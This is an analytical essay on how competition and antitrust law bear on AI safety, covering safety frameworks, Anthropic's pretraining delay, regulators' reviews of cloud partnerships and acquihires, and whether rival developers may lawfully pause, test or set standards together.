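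A publication deadline could also explain the spread of these frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that more than a dozen companies published frameworks after signing the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises made at a government summit in May 2024. The signatories had agreed to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that month, which suggests that the deadline mattered at least as much as competition for staff. Anthropic's example may have influenced the content of their frameworks more than their decision to publish.

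Companies can also copy some parts of a framework more easily than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve frameworks and gave seven companies a score of zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling a dedicated executive risk officer. Companies can copy ways out of their commitments as readily as safeguards. The clauses about competitors spread within months of Anthropic's broader version, and Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat Anthropic's February 2026 decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

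Amodei also admits that, although a race to the top works best when the leading company sets the example, a safety-minded company speeds up everyone else when it takes the lead.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a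 few months apart.

The effect on danger seems to have been much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, so most of the progress happens anyway. Two to three days is only 5% to 7% of six weeks, so if the estimate also holds for Anthropic's own progress, the company gave up much less of its lead than Amodei's comparison suggests. It may still gain something the estimate leaves out if it uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal.

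Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland considers this more significant. If the company kept doing this while AI research was speeding up, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figure is not independent confirmation.

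The delay shows that a developer with close rivals can hold back without an agreement or a legal order, at least for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence for a race to the top, which would require others to follow. It also does not contradict the racing models, some of which predict that a leader can be more cautious. In September Karpf had described Anthropic as winning the race, and in November its share sale raised more than $81 billion.

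Critics had faulted the company's record even before the announcement. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and heads of other AI companies. Within a week there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

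The word "quietly" is unfair to the February decision, which Anthropic announced and explained publicly. But Williams and Freund agree that many people thought the earlier pledge was firmer than it was, and that Anthropic had not corrected them. The statement contains no measurements, so the number and fame of its signatories are better evidence of the company's reputation than of whether competition made it less safe.

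### Without a comparison

The hospital researchers could compare hospitals with similar ones that had fewer rivals. Anthropic's case allows no such comparison, because no similar developer had the frontier to itself in February 2026. Without rivals, Anthropic might have kept its pledge to pause, or it might have dropped the pledge sooner because critics would have had no competitor to praise instead.

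The dates of developers' clauses about competitors do not show whether competition prompted them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs within four months of DeepSeek's release of V3 in late 2024, which is consistent with a reaction to a cheap new rival. But Anthropic had broadened its own clause before V3 appeared, and Google DeepMind published its clause in the month of the Paris summit, which may also explain the timing. Models were also becoming more capable throughout this period, which would have made strict promises harder to keep even for a monopolist.

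A sudden change in rivalry that had nothing to do with safety would be more informative. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable are a fairly close example, since they briefly took it off the market. An investigator with access to internal records could check whether other developers used the time to test for longer. The answer would still be hard to interpret, because the US government later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model, and any developer that became more careful in those weeks may have been responding to the government rather than to reduced competition from Anthropic.

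## Reviewing mergers, investments and cloud partnerships

In most of the AI deals that competition authorities have examined so far, a large technology company either invested billions in a model developer, sold it computing power and gained some say in its business, or hired most of its staff and licensed its technology. Because these deals are not ordinary takeovers, an authority must first decide whether the law treats them as mergers, which often depends on how much influence the larger company gains. Only then can it assess whether rivals would find it harder to get chips, cloud services, data, staff or customers. The CMA decided five of these cases between May 2024 and March 2025 and assessed the effects on competition in only one.

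### What a partnership can do to rivals

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the most detailed public account of these partnerships. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and draws partly on documents the agency compelled the companies to produce. According to public figures, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

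The developers agreed to spend much of this money on the investors' own cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which must spend $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud, and those services cost $1.5 billion to supply. If the developer then fails, the investor's $1.5 billion profit on the services reduces its loss to $2.5 billion, while an investor with no cloud business would have lost the full $4 billion. This helps explain why developers so often raise money from the companies that supply their computing power.

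FTC staff saw several ways competition could suffer. A cloud company with a stake in one developer might keep scarce computing power from others. One provider wrote internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity, though this is evidence of a shortage and not of a refusal to deal. Developers may also find it hard to switch cloud providers. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. A cloud company can also learn about its partner's models, finances and customers while building competing models.

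The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) also raises the concern that Microsoft might restrict rival cloud and software companies' access to OpenAI's models. Lawyers call this foreclosure, and a reviewer has to ask whether the investor would profit from it. Suppose a cloud investor receives 20% of a developer's profits and has enough influence to stop the developer selling through a rival cloud. The developer loses $1 billion in profit, of which the investor bears $200 million. If customers then switch to the investor's cloud and bring it $600 million in profit, the investor is $400 million better off. An investor that owned the whole developer would bear the full $1 billion and end up $400 million worse off. A partial stake that comes with real influence can therefore do more harm than a complete takeover.

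FTC staff did not assess whether any of the companies had broken the law, and warned that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Commissioner Ferguson agreed with part of the report and dissented from the rest (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). In August 2025 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

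### How much influence makes a merger

In the United States, the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares or assets, so the authorities do not have to prove control. The European Commission, by contrast, must find a lasting change of control before it can examine a deal's effects on competition (Fortune, 2024). In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not gained such control over OpenAI (Malay Mail, 2024). The Commission instead used its antitrust rules to examine whether the partnership's exclusivity clauses harmed competitors (ABC News, *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*). Antitrust inquiries can lead to fines, but the companies loosened the exclusivity themselves in January 2025.

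British law covers lower levels of influence. The CMA can review a deal that gives one company a controlling interest in another, the ability to determine its policy (de facto control), or only material influence over that policy. The deal must also pass a size test. At the time of these cases, the target needed more than £70 million in UK turnover, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

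| Deal | CMA decision | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small in the UK; influence left undecided |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later step up to control |

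Mistral was the easiest case, since Microsoft's loan could have become a stake of less than 1% (Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*). Google's investment in Anthropic was much larger, and the two compete directly through Gemini and Claude. But Google held only non-voting shares and had no board seat. Like some other investors, it could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on important business. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) also notes that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. It bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from other investors.

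The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) closed the case solely because the deal was too small to qualify for review. Because the CMA judged Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic separately, it did not test whether having both as shareholders might weaken competition among the three companies, all of which develop models.

Microsoft had a much stronger hold on OpenAI, as its largest investor and for years its only supplier of computing power. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but later described Microsoft's levers over five critical inputs. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence since 2019. The CMA called the influence high but found it fell short of control, because OpenAI had raised money elsewhere, made a deal with Apple and begun to get computing power from other suppliers.

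The CMA therefore never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. Its head of mergers, Joel Bamford, cautioned that this was not "a clean bill of health", and critics linked the outcome to political pressure (BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*). After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27% but no longer had a right of first refusal over new computing contracts.

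### Hiring the company instead of buying it

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA reasoned in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that models quickly become obsolete without the people who develop them. A team and its know-how can therefore count as a business, even without other assets, if they allow the old company's work to continue. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Microsoft/Inflection Sets the Roadmap for CMA Analysis of “Acquihire” Transactions* (2024), no competition authority had published a decision on such a deal before.

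Microsoft's deal with Inflection met the 25% test because the CMA counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products, given Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The CMA still cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot attracted very few British visits and rivals could easily have copied its best features.

The Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but it was below the EU's turnover thresholds. Several national authorities asked the Commission to review it anyway, but withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. In June 2024, Vestager had promised that hiring deals would not "slip through our merger control rules", Fortune reported.

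Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq is the largest test so far. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and another executive, Sunny Madra. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while other reports put it at $20 billion. By September 2026 the Justice Department was examining whether the companies had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia replied that the arrangement supports innovation, and Groq still operates independently (Free Press Journal, *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*).

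American companies have to notify the authorities of most large acquisitions and wait before completing them. A non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers do not usually trigger that duty. The Clayton Act may still apply, but by the time an authority acts the staff have moved, and no court will order engineers to return to their old employer. To judge a deal by its effect rather than its form, a reviewer can ask who could carry on the smaller company's plans the day after the deal closes. Microsoft could carry on Inflection's. It is less clear who could carry on Groq's, and the company's continued existence does not show that it can do so itself.

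Hugging Face is a site where developers publish and download open-weight models. In October 2026, the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of the site would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). An owner that sells chips might favour models that run best on its own chips. Ownership also matters for safety, because the site's owner can decide whether to remove a dangerous model.

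### Too early, then too late

The CMA did not pursue Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. It looked again in February 2023, after Microsoft had committed another $10 billion, and concluded that Microsoft's influence probably dated from 2019 and had not increased. But the CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth inquiry, counted from completion or from when it learns the material facts, whichever is later. By 2023 it could no longer act on the original influence, and had to show that Microsoft had since moved from influence to control.

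In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days with Microsoft's support. This gave the CMA a chance to review the partnership, and it invited comments that December. It formally opened its inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day (CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023)). By then Microsoft had gained and given up an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, and had loosened its exclusivity. The law firm Macfarlanes suggested that the inquiry may have helped bring about such changes. OpenAI's need for computing power was also growing fast, which gave both companies a commercial reason to change the terms.

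An investor can therefore gain influence while a developer is too small to review and keep it once the developer is large. Anthropic could become another example. It is probably large enough now to meet any size test, but Amazon's original investment is years old, so a new review would need a new event, such as a further investment that brought more influence.

Reviewing earlier carries its own risk. Nobody in 2019 could have known what OpenAI would become, and an authority that blocked the investment might have prevented ChatGPT. Parliament has partly addressed the problem. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of supply and £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has a UK connection. This helps with small targets but does not extend the four-month period.

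### Where safety can enter

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to put the company's mission above profit, dismissed Altman. Microsoft then hired him and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without this support, although Microsoft was not the only source of pressure. Merger law considers such influence only for its effect on competition, but a safety overseer would have been interested because an investor with no votes had weakened the board meant to restrain the company.

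Companies can still argue that safety is an efficiency, a benefit of the merger that offsets the harm. Under the American merger guidelines, they must show that they could not achieve the benefit without merging, support it with evidence, and show that it would prevent the loss of competition. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million a year on security, and a merged company would spend $150 million to protect one set of models. If customers' files became safer, that might count as an improvement in quality. A lower chance that a terrorist steals a model would be much harder to count, because it would mostly benefit people outside the market. The authority would also ask why the companies could not share their security methods and stay separate. American courts have almost never allowed a merger because of its efficiencies when they would otherwise have blocked it.

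A failing-firm claim is narrower. The companies must show that the target will probably collapse, has little prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less. A developer that loses billions but can still raise money does not qualify. The requirement to look for another buyer could work against safety. If a careful market leader and a careless newcomer both wanted to buy a bankrupt laboratory, the test would favour the newcomer, even if the newcomer planned to publish the laboratory's most dangerous model.

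National security review is separate from competition review. The American committee that conducts it reviews foreign investment, so it could not stop two American developers from merging. Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers buyers of any nationality and lists AI among its sensitive sectors, and ministers can attach conditions to a deal. They could probably require better protection against theft, but not better treatment of distressed users. Security arguments can also influence competition cases informally. American intelligence officials reportedly supported Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks because it would create a stronger rival to China's Huawei, and the Justice Department settled its case against the deal in June 2025. Two American laboratories could make a similar argument for merging, but getting ahead of China would not necessarily make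 them more careful.

Conditions attached to clearance have to address the harm to competition, so an authority cannot usually use them to demand more safety testing. But it can avoid conditions that make safety worse. Requiring the merged company to sell a copy of a frontier model to a newcomer would restore a competitor but create another place from which someone could steal the model. A ban on sharing information between a company's cloud and model divisions would protect rival developers' secrets, but it should still let cloud staff report a suspicious training run to the government.

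### Could two leading developers merge for safety?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

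OpenAI could keep this promise without a merger by deciding on its own to stop training frontier models, since competition law does not oblige a company to compete. If it agreed with the leader to stop, the rules on horizontal agreements would apply. A merger would avoid those rules because the two would become one company, but it would have to pass merger review.

In the invented industry used earlier to define markets, a merger of the two largest developers, A and B, would create a firm with 70% of the market for closed models and raise the HHI from 3,000 to 5,400. If the market also included the ten open-weight developers, the merged firm would have 35% and the HHI would rise by 600. American authorities would presume the merger illegal under either market definition.

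The companies could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that market shares mean little in such a young industry and that other developers would soon catch up. But this would undermine their safety argument, because rivals strong enough to protect customers would also keep up the competitive pressure that the merger is supposed to reduce to make the race safer. The companies might reconcile the two arguments by showing that weaker rivals could hold down prices without threatening the merged company's lead at the frontier, though proving both points would take unusually good evidence.

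The racing models offer some support for such a merger. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster halved when the leader bought its closest rival. A follower joining the leader is what OpenAI promised, and it is also the kind of merger that competition authorities like least. But unless the merged company made a binding commitment to slow down, the authority would have to trust it to use its bigger lead to improve safety. If the company did make that commitment, the authority would have to ask whether the same commitment would work without a merger.

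An American court would probably not weigh the safety benefit. In the 1963 case behind the 30% test, the Supreme Court held that wider social or economic benefits cannot justify a merger that substantially lessens competition, because Congress had already chosen to put competition first. Even if the federal authorities declined to sue, a state or a private party still could.

British ministers can override competition concerns about certain mergers on public-interest grounds, and can add new grounds with Parliament's approval. In October 2008 they added financial stability and let Lloyds TSB take over HBOS, a bank close to collapse, although the competition authority at the time had warned of a substantial loss of competition. The government then had to put about £20 billion into the merged bank. EU law is less flexible, because national governments can block or restrict a merger to protect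 public security but cannot allow one that the Commission has prohibited.

If British ministers added AI safety as a ground for intervening in mergers, they could attach safety conditions directly. For example, they could require the merged developer to cancel one of its two largest training programmes or to delay a release until outside testers had finished. Without such conditions, they might approve a larger developer that ran all the same projects, much as the merger of Lloyds and HBOS combined the two banks without removing the bad loans.

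## Judging safety agreements between rivals under US law

Developers can agree to test their models together, or to slow down together, without merging. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to such agreements, whether they are contracts or informal understandings. Its text prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, but only unreasonable restraints are illegal. Courts do not accept public safety as a reason for rivals to compete less.

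### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 applies only when independent parties act together. A developer that decides by itself to stop training for six months does not violate it, even if it hopes that rivals will follow. If the rivals see this and each decides to stop too, they still have no agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest the firms agreed, not just that they behaved alike.

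However, firms can form an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain had written to eight film distributors to demand the same terms, naming all eight on each letter. The distributors largely complied, and the Court held that this was enough to infer a conspiracy, since each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others joining. *Buist v. Anthropic*, the September 2026 lawsuit over a proposed slowdown of AI development, depends partly on which of these two cases the developers' public statements more closely resemble.

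### How courts judge an agreement

The per se rule makes certain agreements illegal whatever their effects or the intentions behind them. It covers agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or territories and, usually, restrict output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal scholar Felstead (2025) imagines two leading developers agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can afford safety research. A court could still treat that as price-fixing.

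For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing output or quality.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement also benefits competition.
3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way.

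A court may then weigh the remaining harms and benefits. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, but that step would be easier if all the leading developers had joined the agreement, because customers would have few alternatives.

A restriction that would be illegal alone can be lawful if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. The classic example is an English case from 1711, in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time and in a limited area. The bakery would have been worth less without that promise. Similarly, two developers that test each other's unreleased models might promise not to copy what they see, because neither would give the other access without that promise. But they could do the testing without agreeing to delay their next releases, so a court would judge an agreement to delay separately.

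A developer found liable for an unlawful agreement could owe more than triple its own share of customers' losses. If an agreement among four developers cost customers $100 million, treble damages would bring the award to $300 million, plus legal fees. The customers could collect all of it from one developer, which could not make the others contribute. Losses from a delayed model would be hard to calculate, which gives developers some protection from damages, but a plaintiff seeking only a court order to end the agreement would not have to calculate them.

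### The engineers' safety defence

The main obstacle to a safety agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). About 12,000 of the society's roughly 69,000 members were consulting engineers, who worked on projects such as bridges and office buildings. The society's code of ethics prohibited them from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The client was supposed to choose by reputation and then negotiate a fee. If the talks failed, the client could approach another engineer, but could not compare prices before choosing.

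The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society replied that engineers who competed on price would put less effort into design and produce structures that endangered the public. The trial judge banned the society's rule without deciding whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that he did not need to. Under the rule of reason, a judge may ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and the society was arguing that competition itself was harmful. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

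It also feared that an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the Act in force, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if firms make them badly. An industry that considers competition too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

The Court assumed that competition generally improves safety as well as price, because customers can choose among offers, as in the visible-safety contest. This assumption is more plausible for a bridge that the client will own than for a model that endangers strangers. But developers could not defend an agreement in court by proving that competition makes their models more dangerous, because the justices held that judges may not ask whether competition is good or bad, while accepting that there might be exceptions to their assumption.

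### What the engineers' case left open

The ruling leaves room for agreements that make competition work better. The Court said ethical rules might do this, and the society remained free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. If AI developers agreed on how to measure and report a model's resistance to misuse, buyers could compare models more easily and developers would have more reason to improve them.

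Defendants can also argue that the product could not exist without some cooperation. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules of the game. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court therefore applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football that it would normally have condemned outright, though the NCAA still lost. AI developers might claim that hospitals will not buy any model until the whole industry accepts certain safeguards. They would need evidence from hospitals, and the claim would be hard to make for products that already sell well.

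A footnote in the engineers' case mentions safety restrictions on marketing that courts have upheld where competition did not suffer. Its example is a maker of professional hair products that controlled who could resell them. That precedent is more useful to a developer that restricts its own customers than to rivals that restrict one another.

Two justices would also have left open whether a profession's rules could ever be justified by benefits other than competition. But AI developers are not a profession with a long history of self-regulation. In 1986 the Court rejected a similar defence from dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients from bad decisions about their treatment.

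Courts accept technical standards more readily, provided that the process is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with 230 new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The steel makers said that plastic was a fire hazard, and may have believed it, but they still had to pay treble damages. The Supreme Court said that standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents companies with a stake in the outcome from biasing it. Four developers that wrote a standard only their own models could meet would face the same objection.

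The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for standards bodies and for companies that sign a contract to do research together. If they notify the authorities, they can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. But the Act does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body, and its protection for research ventures excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product.

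### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

Cooperation on safety can also slow progress. The federal government had encouraged American carmakers to work together to reduce exhaust fumes. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay pollution controls.

TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes one of the devices, which fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. According to the Justice Department, the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but had agreed to wait. The department also alleged that executives had falsely claimed new exhaust controls were impossible for the 1966 models, then introduced them because outside companies had developed similar devices. It accused the carmakers of using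 a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for pollution-control patents, which would have given outsiders less reason to invent such devices.

The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work the government said it wanted. They settled in October 1969, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. A later version of the settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay a device or restricting one another's decisions about when to install it, but still allowed them to do research together. The same distinction would suit AI developers, who could look for a better safeguard together as long as each remained free to introduce it first.

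If the allegations were true, the carmakers' motive is easy to understand, because pollution mostly harmed people other than the buyer, and a company that fitted a new device would have shown regulators that its rivals could fit one too. AI developers might have a similar motive to keep quiet about an expensive safeguard that works.

The carmakers still faced other claims after the settlement. The Justice Department had not asked for damages, but in *State of Washington v. General Motors Corporation* (1970), fifteen states asked the Supreme Court to hear their own claims. Private plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* sought court orders that went beyond the settlement.

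### Six forms of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

Researchers proposed cooperation between AI developers before lawyers had examined it closely. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that developers would all be better off if they cooperated on safety instead of racing. In 2020 Brundage and many co-authors recommended measures such as sharing reports of AI incidents. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield then examined how cooperation might conflict with competition law, mainly in the EU.

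Felstead concluded that most joint testing and sharing of incident reports would probably be lawful under US law, but that an agreement to pause would carry considerable risk. The table ranks six measures that the leading developers might agree on.

| Measure | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | Each firm still decides what to sell and when |
| Joint evaluations | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | Tests may reveal a rival's plans |
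| Common standards | Low to moderate | The standard may exclude newcomers |
| Shared minimum testing period | High | It delays firms that could safely release sooner |
| Coordinated pause | Very high | It stops rivals from developing or selling models |
| Cap on training compute | Very high | It limits every model, including safe ones |

If one developer warns another of a trick that defeats both models' safeguards, each can compete as hard as before. The Supreme Court allowed a similar exchange in 1925, when cement makers shared details of contracts so that builders could not deceive them into supplying cement they did not owe. The risk is that developers might also share other information, such as prices or release dates. Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors, recently settled a Justice Department case alleging that its reports had helped the processors raise prices and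 cut output, according to the American Action Forum.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Testing unreleased models would find problems earlier but would also show each company what its rival was about to sell. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why the companies tested only public models, though both also had commercial secrets to protect. An independent tester could examine both companies' unreleased models and tell each one only about shared dangers.

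The risk of a common standard depends mostly on what happens to a firm that fails to meet it. Developers can safely publish a testing method for anyone to use. It would be much riskier to persuade cloud companies to refuse computing power to any developer without a certificate. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a gas burner maker sue over a similar arrangement, in which utilities allegedly refused to supply gas for burners that lacked their association's seal of approval.

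A shared minimum testing period directly affects release dates. Suppose four developers agree to test every model for at least 60 days, and one of them has automated its tests and can finish in 20. That developer has to keep a finished model off the market for another 40 days. The developers would call the rule a quality standard, but a plaintiff could reply that they should have agreed on which tests to run and let the faster company release sooner. That would be a strong argument at the third step of the rule of reason, and the carmakers' settlement prohibited much the same kind of restriction.

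Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga proposed a coordinated pause in 2023. If a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until adequate safeguards were in place. Felstead assesses four versions of the plan. In one, each developer makes its own decision under public pressure, which carries little legal risk. Another is a contract to pause, which could be illegal per se as a restriction on output. In a third, the law requires the pause, and obeying it is not an antitrust violation.

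In the fourth version, each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. The developers have no contract with one another, but Felstead warns that the effect may be the same as if they did, since one company's failed test stops the others' work. An independent auditor with objective tests would at least strengthen the case for using the rule of reason.

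Even if the developers won that point, the pause might still be unlawful. At the first step, customers could show that they had to wait longer for better models. At the second, the developers would need to show a benefit to competition, and preventing an attack on third parties is not one. A Just Security article reaches a similar conclusion about coordinated limits on releasing models with dangerous cyber abilities, although its authors favour an exemption and helped to develop one. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would protect some coordinated delays.

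A cap on training compute would probably be even harder to defend. Unlike a pause, which starts when a model fails a test and ends once its developer fixes the problem, a cap would restrict even models that had passed every test. It would also stop a challenger from overtaking the leaders by training a larger model. The developers could argue that compute is only an input, and that each of them could still improve its models in other ways and sell as many answers as it liked. But factory size is an input too, and a court would be unlikely to see an agreement between rivals to limit it as harmless.

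### What the Frontier Model Forum shares and avoids

The Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, stays near the top of that table. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, on threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and on abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum worked with the members' lawyers to define a narrow scope, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They had also used the arrangement to develop datasets for testing cyber and biological risks.

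The Forum has been more cautious about distillation by Chinese developers. Its director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026) in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The testimony is consistent with Bloomberg's report two months earlier, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), that three members were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying.

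Antitrust law gives companies a reason to treat detection and response differently. If OpenAI tells Google that an account looks suspicious, Google can decide for itself whether to block it. If the two agree to block the account together, they are jointly refusing to serve a customer, which courts call a group boycott and sometimes condemn per se. A court might well accept a joint refusal to serve people who break the companies' terms, but the companies' lawyers would still prefer not to be the first to test that in court.

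It is hard to know how much of this caution the law requires. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share. Just Security reports that developers' employees often blame their lawyers for the lack of cooperation, but acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries may also contribute. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. The Forum could test that view by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan against distillation, though the answer might take months and would not bind private plaintiffs.

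### Asking for a law, and obeying one

US antitrust law allows competitors to lobby together for a law that restricts competition, even if their motives are selfish. Lawyers call this the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, railway companies had campaigned for laws that would hold back the trucking industry. The National Society of Professional Engineers kept this right to lobby when it lost its 1978 Supreme Court case over its ban on competitive bidding. Four AI developers could jointly ask Congress to impose a six-month pause on all of them.

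Rival AI developers could not legally agree to pause until Congress acted. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, DC, who had together refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were free to campaign for higher fees, but their joint refusal was illegal even though its purpose was to change the law. Lobbying a private standards body has weaker protection from antitrust liability than lobbying a government, as the case against the steel conduit makers showed.

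A developer that pauses because a federal law requires it does not break section 1, but an official's encouragement does not give the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it. This distinction matters for the 30-day government review of new frontier models that President Trump ordered in June 2026, because the review is voluntary. Each developer can accept it on its own, but Just Security expects that antitrust fears would probably stop several developers from agreeing to give the government 90 days and release nothing sooner.

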